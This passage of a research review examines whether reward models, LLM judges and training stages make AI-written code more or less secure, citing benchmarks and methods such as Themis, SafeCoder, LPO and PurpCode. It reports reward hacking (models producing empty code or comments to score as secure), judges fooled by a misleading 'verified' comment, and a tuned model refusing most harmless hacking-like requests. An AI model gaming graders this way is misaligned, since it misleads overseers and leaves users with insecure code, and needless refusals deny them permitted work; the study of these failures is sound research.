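LLM judges can be told what to grade, but many reward models receive no such instruction, so any weight they give to security has to come from their training data. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested more than 50 reward models on about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages, and scored security separately from correctness, speed, memory use and readability.

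The benchmark has 991 security pairs. Most (769) come from GitHub, where a developer changed a single file to fix a vulnerability and the project accepted the change. Several language models had to agree that the change had one clear purpose, and a model then wrote a request that either the old or the new code could answer. Another 173 pairs come from CodePrefBench. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the secure version the higher score, so random scoring would get about 50% of pairs right.

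| Reward model | Correctness | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 78.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 87.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8% | 73.3% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4% | 73.3% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5% | 57.6% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 49.6% |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 94.6% |

Athene had the best security score of any existing model. The team trained its own model, Themis-RM, on pairs for all five properties. The smaller version of AceCodeRM, a reward model for code, did little better than chance on security, and the larger version did no better than chance. Some models that write out their grades in words scored far below 50% on security. The team attributes this to grades too coarse to separate similar programs.

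Paul and colleagues conclude that current reward models are largely unusable for judging properties such as security. The results are more encouraging on whether training pushes security out. A reward model that systematically penalised protective code would score below 50% even without ties, but the strong general-purpose models in the table scored the secure version higher in about three pairs out of four. If the same held for the answers a model writes during training, the reward would favour security more often than not.

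The average could still hide the loss of particular protections. In 215 of the 991 pairs, Athene scored the vulnerable program at least as high as the secure one. If most of the missing ownership checks were in those pairs, training with Athene could make ownership checks rarer even while reducing other flaws. In the reward formula, the size of the difference in scores also matters as much as its direction, but accuracy measures only the direction.

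The preference for secure code may come partly from training on correctness. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model only on pairs in which one program was more correct than the other. It then chose the secure program in 75.6% of the security pairs, about as often as the good general-purpose models. The team attributes this to developers often improving other properties of a program in the same change that improves its function. A security fix may also resemble a bug fix, as with the database query that works for a customer called O'Brien.

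The same model trained on all five kinds of pairs reached 93.3% on security, and its correctness score rose slightly, from 90.3% to 91.8%. So a reward model can get better at recognising secure code without getting worse at recognising working code. These scores don't show whether a coding model trained with such rewards would write code that is both secure and correct.

### Everyday choices between two answers

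The pairs in these benchmarks differ mainly in one property, unlike the options people choose between in their own work. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, studied about 500 real choices from each of three sources. In Copilot Arena, a code editor extension, developers choose between two suggested completions for the file they are working on. In Chatbot Arena, people ask a question and compare two chatbots' answers, and the researchers kept only questions about code. In EDIT-Bench, developers highlight some code, describe a change and choose between two edited versions.

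Their method, TRACE, first measures how well a judge predicts these choices. The researchers showed each pair in both orders to 13 judges, including general-purpose models such as GPT-5, models built for judging, and two reward models. For the main comparison, they discarded cases where a judge's choice changed with the order.

The next step is to find out what the choices depend on. A language model described how the answers differed in a sample of pairs, and three engineers explained their own choices for 30 pairs from each source. A language model then merged the descriptions and explanations into ten criteria per source, such as conciseness, clarity and robustness.

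Finally, GPT-5.1 marked which answer in each pair did better on each criterion. If $s_i$ is 1 when answer A does better on criterion $i$, −1 when answer B does, and 0 when they are equal, a logistic regression estimates the weight $\beta_i$ of each criterion:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \beta_i s_i}}$$

A weight of 0.5 means doing better on that criterion, with everything else equal, multiplies the odds of being chosen by about 1.6. The researchers fitted one regression to the developers' choices and a separate one to each judge's, then subtracted the developers' weight from the judge's. A positive difference means the criterion influenced the judge's choices more than the developers'.

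The best judges beat chance by 18 percentage points on completions, 17 on chat answers and only six on edits. Part of their disagreement with the developers is a matter of taste. When other people judged 30 pairs from each source, the majority agreed with the original developer on 83% of completions, 70% of chat answers and 67% of edits.

None of the 30 criteria mentions security, and neither do the judges' instructions, which suggest considering factors such as "relevance, accuracy, and style" for completions and chat answers. Security may have influenced some choices, but too few for it to become a separate criterion, especially since two suggested completions typically differed by only about five lines. Either way, a company that trained a reward model on choices like these would find few clear examples of a developer choosing an answer because it was safer.

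The criteria closest to security are error handling and robustness. In one of the paper's examples, a developer preferred the less robust edit, which had more comments, while the LLM judge preferred the more robust one, which had fewer. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) reports that an earlier study by Tong and Zhang found an LLM evaluator too strict on partly correct programs because it demanded unnecessary error handling. These cases suggest that automated judges might push a coding model towards more defensive code while users push it towards less.

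The regressions don't confirm that pattern. None of the 35 statistically detectable differences between a judge and the developers involved error handling in completions or robustness in edits. Two related criteria did show a difference. For edits, a small reward model gave more weight than the developers did to careful handling of data types and errors, which the researchers illustrate with code that rejects a negative number. For completions, OpenAI's o3-mini gave less weight than the developers did to a criterion that combines explanation with ethical awareness. The researchers' example is a comment about masking personal data before logging it.

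Neither result is strong. With 13 judges and 30 criteria there were 390 comparisons, so about 20 differences of this kind could appear by chance. Finding no difference is also weak evidence, because the weights are uncertain with only 500 choices per source. Robustness is an imperfect proxy for security. An invoice endpoint that shows a polite message when a file is missing is more robust than one that crashes, but it can still send out another customer's invoice.

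The Copilot Arena data are also limited as evidence about ordinary users, because the researchers kept only cases where the developer accepted the second suggestion. They excluded the others because someone who accepts the first suggestion may never have looked at the second. A company can still include such a choice in its training data as a preference.

### Comments and padding that sway LLM judges

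A grader that favours secure code can still reward the wrong thing if it relies on how the code looks. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the look of code affects LLM judges, using solutions to programming puzzles in five languages. For each language they took 200 puzzles, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They asked six LLM judges whether each solution was correct, then changed the solutions without changing what they did and asked again.

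The simplest change was to put the comment "correct code" at the top. The table shows the share of incorrect Python programs that each judge approved.

| Judge | Original program | With the comment "correct code" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 42% |

Other comments lowered approval. When a comment described the wrong task, GPT-4o approved 61% of the correct Python programs, down from 85%. Approval fell less when the programmer admitted in a comment to being a beginner.

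Code that never runs could also make a judge more likely to approve a program. Adding one complete but unused function had no consistent effect across judges, but adding eight raised Gemini's approval of incorrect Python programs from 37% to 53%, and of correct ones from 80% to 89%. Asking Gemini to write test cases before deciding reduced some of these effects without removing them.

If judges treat protective code in the same way, a coding model could earn a higher reward by appearing careful. For the invoice endpoint, a comment would be enough:

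```python
# Access to this invoice has been verified
return send_file(os.path.join("/srv/invoices", name))
```

The researchers tested correctness, not security, so it is uncertain how many judges this comment would mislead. One result from CodePrefBench suggests that it would not mislead all of them. When Liu and colleagues restored the comments they had removed from the programs, their two judges became four to six points less accurate on correctness, but their accuracy on security hardly changed. But those judges were told to look for security, and the comments were ordinary ones, not written to mislead.

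A judge's prompt can have similar effects even when the code stays the same. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave judges pairs of one good and one bad answer, with a short note about each. In one condition, the notes called the first answer a refined revision and the second the original draft. With these notes, the small model Qwen3-4B picked the good answer more often when that answer came first (77%, compared with 68% without the notes) and less often when it came second (65%, compared with 75%).

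The direction of such effects is hard to predict. When a note described the first answer as "extended" and "highly detailed", the same judge became less likely to choose it, although Moon's team had found that real padding won approval. In a task about choosing the correct test for a program, a note that mentioned rich formatting and trivia also lowered a GPT model's accuracy from 77% to 63%.

Newer judges are much better at finding ordinary bugs than the models Moon's team tested. Farrag had six models from late 2026, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, review short Python and Java programs. After Farrag corrected errors in the benchmark's labels, the models accepted only 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. Asking them to explain their verdict and propose a fix raised the rejection rate for correct programs to 5.9%. The bugs all violated a written requirement,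 unlike a missing ownership check in code whose user never asked for one. Farrag also did not test whether reassuring comments still mislead such models.

### The raters behind commercial models

None of these studies covers the raters AI companies hire or the preference data they collect. It is unknown how often those raters notice a missing ownership check, whether they run the code, how long they spend on each answer, or how many have any security training.

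Their instructions are also unknown, and could matter as much as they did for CodePrefBench's small judges. Instructions may affect human raters less, since most of the pairs looked equally secure even to developers who were trying to find a difference. If human raters use a checklist like the Qwen Team's, which includes qualities such as accuracy and usefulness, they could give full marks to an endpoint that returns the right invoice to the right customer, even if it also returns that invoice to everyone else.

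## Did helpfulness training make the code less secure than before?

The most direct way to answer this question is to test one model after each stage of its training. A developer would save a copy after each stage (pretraining, instruction tuning, preference training and test-based reinforcement learning), then give every copy the same tasks without mentioning security. The developer would count how many of each copy's answers work and how many of those also resist attack, and report the results for each protection separately.

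The secure share of the working code should stay about level from one copy of the model to the next if training neglected security, and fall if training traded security for helpfulness. A company that trains models could run this test on copies it already has. The closest published data cover only instruction tuning in small models.

### Six small models before and after instruction tuning

He and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 as a baseline for SafeCoder, their method of mixing security examples into instruction tuning. They gave six base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters ordinary instruction tuning, without the security examples. They trained the three coding models on about 33,000 programming examples and the three general models on about 18,000 conversations with chatbots.

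The researchers repeated the test they had used for security reminders, but without the reminders. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 60 short tasks, both before and after tuning. The researchers discarded programs that didn't compile and checked the rest with CodeQL. The last two columns of the table show how often each model solved a problem from HumanEval, a separate set of small programming problems, on the first attempt.

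| Model | Secure, before | Secure, after | HumanEval, before | HumanEval, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | 14.9% | 20.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3% | 68.3% | 21.2% | 30.7% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | 28.6% | 36.8% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 67.1% | 69.9% | 51.2% | 48.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.8% | 59.2% | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | 27.2% | 35.2% |

The secure share rose in all six models, by about 6.5 points on average. It would have fallen if training had simply traded security for helpfulness. The largest gains were in the four models that improved on HumanEval. Their HumanEval scores rose by 5 to 10 points and their secure share by 7 to 10 points. Phi-2 and Llama 2 did not improve on HumanEval, and their secure share rose by only about 3 points. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but this one fits the idea that good example answers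 teach some secure habits along with working code.

The researchers also compared models tuned to follow requests with models that weren't, by giving every model the same opening lines of a program to continue. For the tuned models, they added a short request and placed the opening lines at the start of the answer. The comparison is reasonable because all the models were completing the same code, although the added request could have affected the results.

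He and colleagues emphasise how insecure the tuned models still were, with 30% to 41% of their programs containing the flaw. They say this is because ordinary instruction tuning has no mechanism for addressing security. But the share of secure programs rose slightly in their data, which suggests that it can improve without one.

### Gains and losses behind the average

The average hides large changes in both directions. He and colleagues list the results for StarCoder-1B task by task. Its secure share rose by more than 10 points on 19 of the 60 tasks and fell by more than 10 points on eight. These are some of the tasks:

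| Task | Secure, before | Secure, after |
|---|---|---|
| Load a YAML file (Python) | 35% | 100% |
| Hash a password (Python) | 30% | 97% |
| List the files in a directory (Python) | 44% | 100% |
| Read a requested file from a folder (Python) | 66% | 74% |
| Return an image from a folder (Python) | 45% | 15% |
| Add a link that opens in a new tab (JavaScript) | 99% | 14% |
| Generate an RSA key (Java) | 38% | 0% |
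| Generate a random number as a password (JavaScript) | 93% | 0% |

If tuning had traded security for convenience, the losses should be mostly in protections that users can notice. Two of the losses roughly fit. Returning an image safely takes a path check, which adds lines, and the link needs an extra attribute that stops the new page from accessing the old one. But the model got slightly better at the other Python task that needs a path check, reading a requested file.

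The other two losses don't fit a trade. A secure RSA key length adds no code, yet the secure share fell to zero in Java, and from 74% to 54% on a similar task in Go. Secure random numbers are no harder to write either:

```js
Math.floor(Math.random() * 1000000)   // an attacker may be able to predict it
crypto.randomInt(1000000)             // secure
```

The secure version is shorter, apart from a line that loads the library. Poor example answers would explain these losses better than a trade-off between security and helpfulness would. If the programming examples often used short keys and `Math.random`, the model would have learned both habits without gaining anything in return. Good examples would also explain the gains, since loading YAML safely mostly means calling a different function. Nobody has tested this explanation.

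These results come from one small model, apparently after a single training run, so another run might change some of them. None of the 60 tasks tests whether the code includes an ownership check, which is one of the protections a model would be most likely to drop if it gave up security to be more helpful.

### How far the result extends

The rise could partly come from discarding programs that didn't compile. Suppose a base model often makes syntax errors when it attempts the longer, secure version of a program. Discarding those attempts lowers its secure share, so tuning that only reduced syntax errors would look like an improvement in security. The opposite bias is also possible, if the base model's broken programs were mostly insecure.

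CodeQL also can't test whether a program works. In *Secure-Instruct*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of test can change the result. They retested two SafeCoder models, trained on ordinary and security examples together, and compared them with their base models.

| Model | CodeQL, base | CodeQL, after SafeCoder | Security tests, base | Security tests, after SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
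| CodeLlama-7B | 47.6% | 60.6% | 17.8% | 17.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.5% | 60.4% | 20.4% | 17.4% |

CodeQL showed a clear improvement, but the security tests in CWEval, which run the code, showed none. The team checked 291 programs that CodeQL had passed and judged all of them secure, so missed flaws probably don't explain the difference. The two sets of tasks differ, and a program that doesn't work at all can fail CWEval's security tests. Li and colleagues did not test models with ordinary instruction tuning alone, so it is unknown whether the rise in the six models would also appear in a test that runs the code.

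The three general models learned from conversations with OpenAI and Anthropic chatbots that had already been trained to be helpful, so their gains may come from copying a stronger model. The gains also suggest that the chatbots' answers were no less secure than the code the small base models wrote on their own.

Results are less uniform for models tuned by their own developers. He and colleagues included the official instruction-tuned versions of CodeLlama-7B and Mistral 7B in their test of security reminders. Without a reminder, the official CodeLlama wrote secure programs 63.1% of the time, compared with 57.0% for its base model. The official Mistral did so 54.7% of the time, slightly below its base model's 55.5%, although the researchers' own tuning had raised the same base model to 63.1%. Mistral's secure rate therefore differed by about eight points depending on which set of example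 answers it was tuned on, which makes it hard to say what instruction tuning does in general.

In the comparison described earlier, Vallez and colleagues found fewer flaws after tuning in four of six pairs of base models and their official tuned versions. All six models that He and colleagues tuned themselves also improved, making ten improvements in 12 comparisons, though CodeLlama models appear in both studies. The only model that got worse was the 70-billion-parameter CodeLlama, the largest in either set. One model is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that results from small models apply to large ones.

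A newer study, *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026), adds little evidence. It tested ten open-weight models, including three pairs of a base model and its tuned version, mainly to see whether they follow insecure instructions planted in code comments. On ordinary tasks without such instructions, only 1.7% to 5.1% of each model's completions had a weakness of at least medium severity, so it is hard to tell whether tuning made the code less secure.

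### Preference training and reinforcement learning

The suspicion that models give up security to please users and pass tests is mainly about preference training and test-based reinforcement learning. A limited search found no studies that measured the same model's security before and after general preference training, or before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only passing tests.

The gap isn't surprising, because researchers seldom check for side effects. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to make AI-written code more readable, efficient or secure, and only 70 measured any of these qualities other than the one targeted. Wu and colleagues, who trained models with a reward for secure code, note that reinforcement learning for code has mostly aimed to produce code that works correctly or runs efficiently.

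That team's experiment comes closest to the missing comparison. To find out how much their security reward mattered, they also trained the already instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder without it. The remaining reward favoured correctly formatted answers close in length to the model's earlier ones.

Averaged over two security benchmarks, the share of the model's code that was secure was 47.6% before this training and 48.1% after it. Its functionality score rose from 57.3% to 59.7%. The reward did not include security, and security stayed level, as we would expect if training leaves unrewarded qualities unchanged. But the reward also did not depend on passing tests, and it discouraged large changes to the code. It penalised heavy cuts more readily than added lines, which may have helped preserve the extra code that security checks need. A human rater who prefers short answers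 would instead push the model to cut code.

Other reinforcement learning studies reward the model for writing secure code, so they can't show what happens without that reward. Yao and colleagues combined test results with a static analyser's findings. Le and colleagues trained models with six different security rewards, always giving a program's security score the same weight as the share of ordinary tests it passed. With the security score's weight set to zero, the same training would reward only code that works. Comparing how much of the model's code is secure before and after such a run would show whether this kind of training makes it less secure.

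*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) measured security before and after preference training, but the preferences were about security itself. A small Qwen model learned first from example answers and then from pairs of preferred and rejected programs. It wrote secure code 88.9% of the time after the first step and 88.3% after the second. This suggests that preference training adds little security once a model has learned from good examples, but it doesn't show what happens when raters care more about short answers or quick demonstrations than about security.

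### Are larger models less secure?

The remaining evidence comes from comparing different models, so other differences between them could also explain the results. Zhuo, Zebaze and colleagues (2024) concluded in *ASTRAIOS* that larger models are more likely to write insecure code. If larger models are also better at pleasing users, this could be a sign that models give up security for helpfulness.

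The team used seven methods to tune StarCoder models of four sizes on GitHub code changes and general conversations, then tested the models on 40 of the scenarios that Pearce's team wrote for GitHub Copilot. One method, full tuning, adjusts every parameter. Another, (IA)³, adjusts less than 0.03% of them and hardly changed how well the model predicted the example answers, so it roughly shows how a barely tuned model behaves.

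| | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | 16 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure, full tuning | 22.6% | 27.4% | 21.2% | 38.3% |
| Insecure, (IA)³ | 34.8% | 25.2% | 23.1% | 30.4% |
| Insecure, average of seven methods | 29.2% | 25.0% | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| Python problems solved, full tuning | 17.0% | 25.2% | 32.4% | 38.5% |

The evidence that larger models write less secure code comes from the largest model. The average share of insecure code fell slightly between 1 and 7 billion parameters, then jumped at 16 billion. Programming ability rose steadily over the same range, so if gains in ability directly reduced security, security should have declined more steadily.

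Full tuning didn't consistently make the code less secure than (IA)³ either. Its share of insecure code was lower at 1 and 7 billion parameters and higher at 3 and 16 billion. This is only a rough check, because the methods used different learning rates and Zhuo and colleagues did not test the untuned base models. They suggest that larger models absorb more of their data, including insecure programs. If so, pretraining may have caused the jump. The results favour neither neglect nor a trade.

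In July 2026, Veracode found little difference in security between larger and smaller models. Models with more than 100 billion parameters passed 53% of its security tests on average, compared with 51% for both medium and small models. The models come from many developers and differ in much more than size, but the result makes it unlikely that security generally declines as models get larger.

Some newer models have had higher vulnerability rates than older ones from the same company. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 15.0% on one benchmark, higher than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's. According to the paper, age alone can't explain the difference, because the training data and instruction tuning both changed between generations.

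Kadam recounts a similar case from Sonar, which sells code analysis tools. A newer model passed more benchmark tests than an older one, but its bugs were more severe. Sonar also found no direct correlation between the number of problems a model solves and the number of flaws in its working solutions. Isolated declines like these could occur if helpfulness training made models less secure, but also if new pretraining data happened to contain worse code or if security varied roughly at random between releases.

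### Do reasoning and coding models differ?

Over a longer period, Veracode's results look more like neglect. According to its spring 2026 update, the share of answers with correct syntax has risen from about 50% to 95% since 2023, while the security pass rate has stayed between 45% and 55%. Veracode gives much the same explanation as the theory of neglect, which is that developers train models on signals such as test results and user acceptance, and insecure code can do as well on those as secure code.

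But the trend could be level because better pretraining made models more secure while later training made them less so. The early and recent pass rates also aren't fully comparable, because Veracode scans only code that compiles. The early rates therefore leave out roughly half of the answers, while the recent ones leave out very few.

Veracode also argues that models write whatever is most common in public code, such as database queries built by joining pieces of text. That can't be the full explanation, because models usually avoid SQL injection in the same tests. Ordinary instruction tuning may have helped them do so. For StarCoder-1B, it raised the share of secure code from 62% to 100% on a Python database task and from 51% to 81% on a Go database task.

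The largest difference between related models in Veracode's tests is between one that reasons, meaning it works through a problem before answering, and one that doesn't. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 70% pass rate, while GPT-5-chat, a version without reasoning, had 52%. That difference is about 14 of the test's 80 tasks, which is hard to attribute to chance. Across the models in the July 2026 report, the average pass rate was 56% with reasoning and 51% without.

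Reasoning models write more secure code than other models, which is evidence against the idea that helpfulness training made code much less secure. Wu and colleagues note that developers increasingly train reasoning with rewards such as passing tests. If those rewards strongly discouraged protective code, reasoning models should do worse than the others. The training may still have made code slightly less secure. Veracode suggests that reasoning works like an internal code review, which could restore protections that the training had made less likely.

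The 18-point difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5-chat has another possible explanation. GPT-5-chat is meant for conversation, so it may have had more training on users' approval, which could have made its code less secure. Both explanations fit the difference, so it doesn't help us tell whether training neglected security or traded it for helpfulness.

Later results also weaken the case that reasoning explains GPT-5's lead. In its spring 2026 update, Veracode reported that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-4.1, within the margin of error. It did not say how much reasoning it had allowed these models. If they used as much as GPT-5 had, something else must account for part of GPT-5's lead.

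Models built for programming offer another rough comparison, because their developers have probably trained them more to write code that passes tests. In July 2026, coding models passed 51% of Veracode's security tests on average, and general models passed 52%. If training on tests removed protections, the coding models should have scored clearly lower. The similar scores fit better with training that neglected security than with training that removed protections. This evidence is weak, because leading general models are also trained heavily on code, and the two groups differ in size, age and developer.

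### Security and general ability

Kadam found that security rose with general ability across 13 current models. If preference training had lowered security enough to outweigh the other improvements in stronger models, security would have fallen as ability rose. A smaller effect could still be hidden, because stronger models have usually had better pretraining and their developers may have added security training, both of which could raise security even while preference training lowered it somewhat.

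The pattern may also have little to do with what models do by default, since the SusVibes requests in Kadam's tests probably included a security reminder. If stronger models follow that reminder better, they would score higher even without being more likely to add an ownership check that nobody requested. That could help explain why Kadam saw security rise with ability while Veracode, which gives no reminder, saw little change for most of the time since 2023.

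In Kadam's results, the stronger models wrote more secure code but not more efficient code. Ordinary tests often accept slow code just as they accept insecure code, so if neglect were the only factor, security might have stayed level too. Something seems to have raised it, perhaps deliberate security training or the overlap between security fixes and ordinary bug fixes.

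## Can training restore secure defaults without breaking the code?

Developers can also train a model directly on secure code rather than rely on general training to improve security. If the model learns to add protections and its code still works as well as before, developers don't have to choose between security and working code, and any loss of security from ordinary training is avoidable.

### Learning from pairs of programs

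SafeCoder, which He and colleagues published in 2024, mixes security examples into ordinary instruction tuning. Each example contains a request and two programs that fulfil it, one secure and one vulnerable, like the two RSA programs with different key lengths. GPT-4 wrote the requests, following instructions to describe what the programs do without mentioning any security features. The model therefore trains on requests like those from users who never ask for security.

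The two programs in a pair are nearly identical, with only about 9% of their tokens differing on average. SafeCoder trains the model only on those tokens. If $m_t$ is 1 for a token that differs and 0 for any other, the losses for the secure and the vulnerable program are

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{sec}} = -\sum_t m_t \log P(o_t \mid o_{<t}, i) \qquad \mathcal{L}^{\text{vul}} = -\sum_t m_t \log\big(1 - P(o_t \mid o_{<t}, i)\big)$$

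The first loss is the usual instruction-tuning loss, limited to the tokens that make the program secure. The second penalizes the model for giving a high probability to the vulnerable tokens. Suppose the key length 1024 is a single token and the model has a 60% chance of writing it. The second loss is then $-\ln 0.4$, or about 0.92. Lowering the chance to 10% cuts the loss to 0.11. When the researchers applied the losses to whole programs instead, 80% of StarCoder-1B's code was secure, compared with 92% under the full method.

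Good pairs of vulnerable and fixed code are scarce. The researchers searched 145 million code changes on GitHub for small ones that looked like security fixes, then used CodeQL to confirm that a flaw had disappeared, which left only 465 usable pairs. Adding an older, hand-checked collection brought the total to 1,268 pairs covering 25 types of weakness.

That raised the share of programs free of the tested flaw to between 89% and 93% across the six tuned models, compared with 59% to 70% after ordinary tuning alone. The models scored only 0.9 to 2.7 points lower on HumanEval, the set of small programming problems, than after ordinary tuning.

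SVEN, an earlier method, showed a trade-off between security and function on the same data. It took a model that had already been instruction-tuned and trained it on security, with a penalty for departing from its previous output. Changing the strength of the penalty improved one but worsened the other. SafeCoder largely avoided this trade-off by training for security and function at the same time, so a trade-off in one experiment may come from the training method rather than from any conflict between security and working code.

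But SafeCoder mostly taught the models to avoid particular flaws. Jingxuan He and colleagues also tested four of the models on types of weakness that the security examples didn't cover.

| Secure share of programs | Flaws in the training data, ordinary tuning | Flaws in the training data, SafeCoder | Other flaws, ordinary tuning | Other flaws, SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 63% | 92% | 61% | 57% |
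| CodeLlama-7B | 67% | 91% | 49% | 50% |
| Phi-2 | 70% | 91% | 63% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 90% | 58% | 67% |

Only Mistral clearly improved on the other flaws. A model trained this way might learn to choose a long encryption key and still leave out the ownership check from an invoice endpoint.

Later teams also found much larger losses of function when they applied SafeCoder to newer models. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The share of code in which CodeQL found no flaw rose from 40% to 98% on one benchmark, but the joint pass rate on CWEval's Python tasks fell from 48% to 20%. The model also became far too cautious, answering 26% of a set of harmless requests that resemble hacking, down from 90%.

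This may not be a fair test of the idea. He and colleagues designed SafeCoder for base models and say it doesn't address models that are already instruction-tuned, as the Qwen model was. The ordinary examples in SafeCoder's mix are also old, and training on them may have undone some of the better training the model had already received.

### Preference training on the tokens that matter

Preference training on pairs of secure and insecure programs can easily miss the difference between them, because it normally compares the probabilities of two whole answers. When the programs differ by only a few tokens, hundreds of irrelevant tokens dilute the training signal.

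*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) proposes localized preference optimization (LPO) as a remedy. GPT-4o first wrote about 10,000 Python examples, each with a task, an insecure program, a secure one and an explanation of the flaw. Small models then learned to write a short security analysis followed by the secure program. The next stage raised the probability of tokens found only in the secure program relative to those found only in the insecure one. A second term in the loss kept training the model on the rest of the secure program, so that it would still write working code.

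The table shows the results for StarCoder2-7B. The middle column gives the share of valid programs in which CodeQL or Bandit, another static analyser, reported any security flaw. The last column gives the share of ordinary programming problems the model solved on the first attempt.

| Training | Programs with a reported flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56% | 33% |
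| Secure examples only | 32% | 38% |
| Secure examples, then standard preference training | 32% | 38% |
| Secure examples, then LPO | 11% | 39% |
| LPO without the term for the rest of the program | 8% | 27% |
| LPO without the written security analysis | 12% | 19% |

Standard preference training added nothing to what the model had learned from examples. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* found a similar result with its small Qwen model. Dilution could explain both results. If so, they are weak evidence on whether preferences can teach security, because LPO used the same pairs as the standard method and cut the flaw rate by about two-thirds.

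LPO made some models worse at solving programming problems. Mistral 7B solved 37% of the problems after training on the secure examples, but only 29% after LPO. On a second set of problems, all four models' scores fell by between 0.3 and 3.5 points after LPO. The researchers noticed that the models sometimes wrote more complicated code to make it more secure, with extra error handling and wrapper functions. Even so, every model solved more problems on the first attempt than it had before any of this training.

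LPO also generalized better than SafeCoder to flaws missing from its training data. The researchers removed every example of the weaknesses that appear in two of their benchmarks and trained StarCoder2 again. On one benchmark, 17% of the resulting model's programs had a reported flaw, compared with 11% after training on all the data and 56% originally. The training data covered 431 types of weakness, many of them related, so the model may have learned about the missing types from similar ones.

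These security scores come from the same two analysers that the researchers used to clean the training data. The researchers measured function on separate tasks, so their results don't include how often the same code passes both the security and function tests.

### Why more hardening can make the code worse

Cleaning the training data too many times can make a model worse at programming without making its code more secure. The analysers found flaws in 37.4% of the programs that GPT-4o had labelled secure. Sending GPT-4o the warnings once and asking for a correction reduced this to 12.7%. Three rounds reduced it to 9.4%, but the programs became overbuilt. A StarCoder2 model trained on the three-round data solved 36.5% of the programming problems, compared with 38.9% for one trained on the one-round data, and its code was no more secure.

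In an experiment that Kadam reviews, researchers asked GPT-4o to keep improving ten secure programs over 40 rounds, and critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6% after five iterations. In another study that Kadam cites, screening a model's changes with a static analyser raised the rate of hidden declines in security from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the analyser's rules missed the removal of existing protections.

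Reinforcement learning makes this kind of problem more serious, because the model can discover any answer that scores well. If the reward only counts flaws, the simplest such answer is an empty program, which has no flaws and so gets the highest score. Kadam reports that Yao and colleagues found that a model trained only on code quality learned to produce empty code or comments. LPO without its second term failed similarly, producing incoherent code that an analyser may pass as secure.

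The same problem arose with PurpCode, which trains a model in two stages. In the first, called rule learning, the model receives security rules and hints about the flaw that a task is likely to lead to, then writes an analysis and an answer. For a request to load a YAML file, for example, the model should note in its analysis that `yaml.safe_load` is safer than `yaml.load`. Automatic checks select the good answers, and the model learns to produce them without the task-specific hints. The second stage is reinforcement learning on a mixture of security tasks, ordinary programming tasks and questions about security.

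At first, Liu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for passing every check and 0 otherwise, and the model learned that writing no code always counts as "secure". For security tasks, they then changed the reward to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code and 0 for vulnerable code. They reward refusals because the model should refuse requests for malicious code. But 0.8 is generous, since refusing gets a higher average reward than writing code whenever the model's code would be secure less than 80% of the time.

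The other tasks, which reward code that passes tests and penalise needless refusals, seem to have limited this. The 14-billion-parameter model answered 97% of 589 harmless programming requests with secure code, up from 84%.

| PurpCode, 14 billion parameters | Before | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw found by CodeQL (CodeLMSec) | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
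| No flaw found by Amazon's CodeGuru (CyberSecEval) | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| Functional and secure (CWEval, Python) | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Ordinary problems solved (HumanEval+) | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| Ordinary problems solved (MBPP+) | 68.5% | 64.0% | 66.4% |

Ordinary programming hardly suffered, with one score rising by 2.5 points and the other falling by 2.1. The gain in security depends heavily on the measure. The first row suggests that PurpCode almost eliminated insecure code, but the joint pass rate rose by only four points. That rise may be a single task, because all the CWEval scores in this comparison are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 tasks. The models also received standing safety instructions during the tests, so the results are an imperfect measure of secure defaults.

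### Rewarding small repairs

SecCoderX, a method from Wu and colleagues, tries to prevent empty answers by comparing each new program with what the model wrote before training. The researchers started with collections of real vulnerable code and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate projects in which that code might appear, along with 24,000 programming requests likely to provoke the same flaws. A reward model with 8 billion parameters then checked whether each answer contained the flaw its request was meant to provoke.

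This reward model is useful but makes many mistakes. Across four test sets, it caught 81% of the vulnerable programs on average, but about 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Writing functional tests for 24,000 requests would have been too expensive, so the team used similarity to the model's earlier answer as a rough substitute. The full reward is

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{sim}})$$

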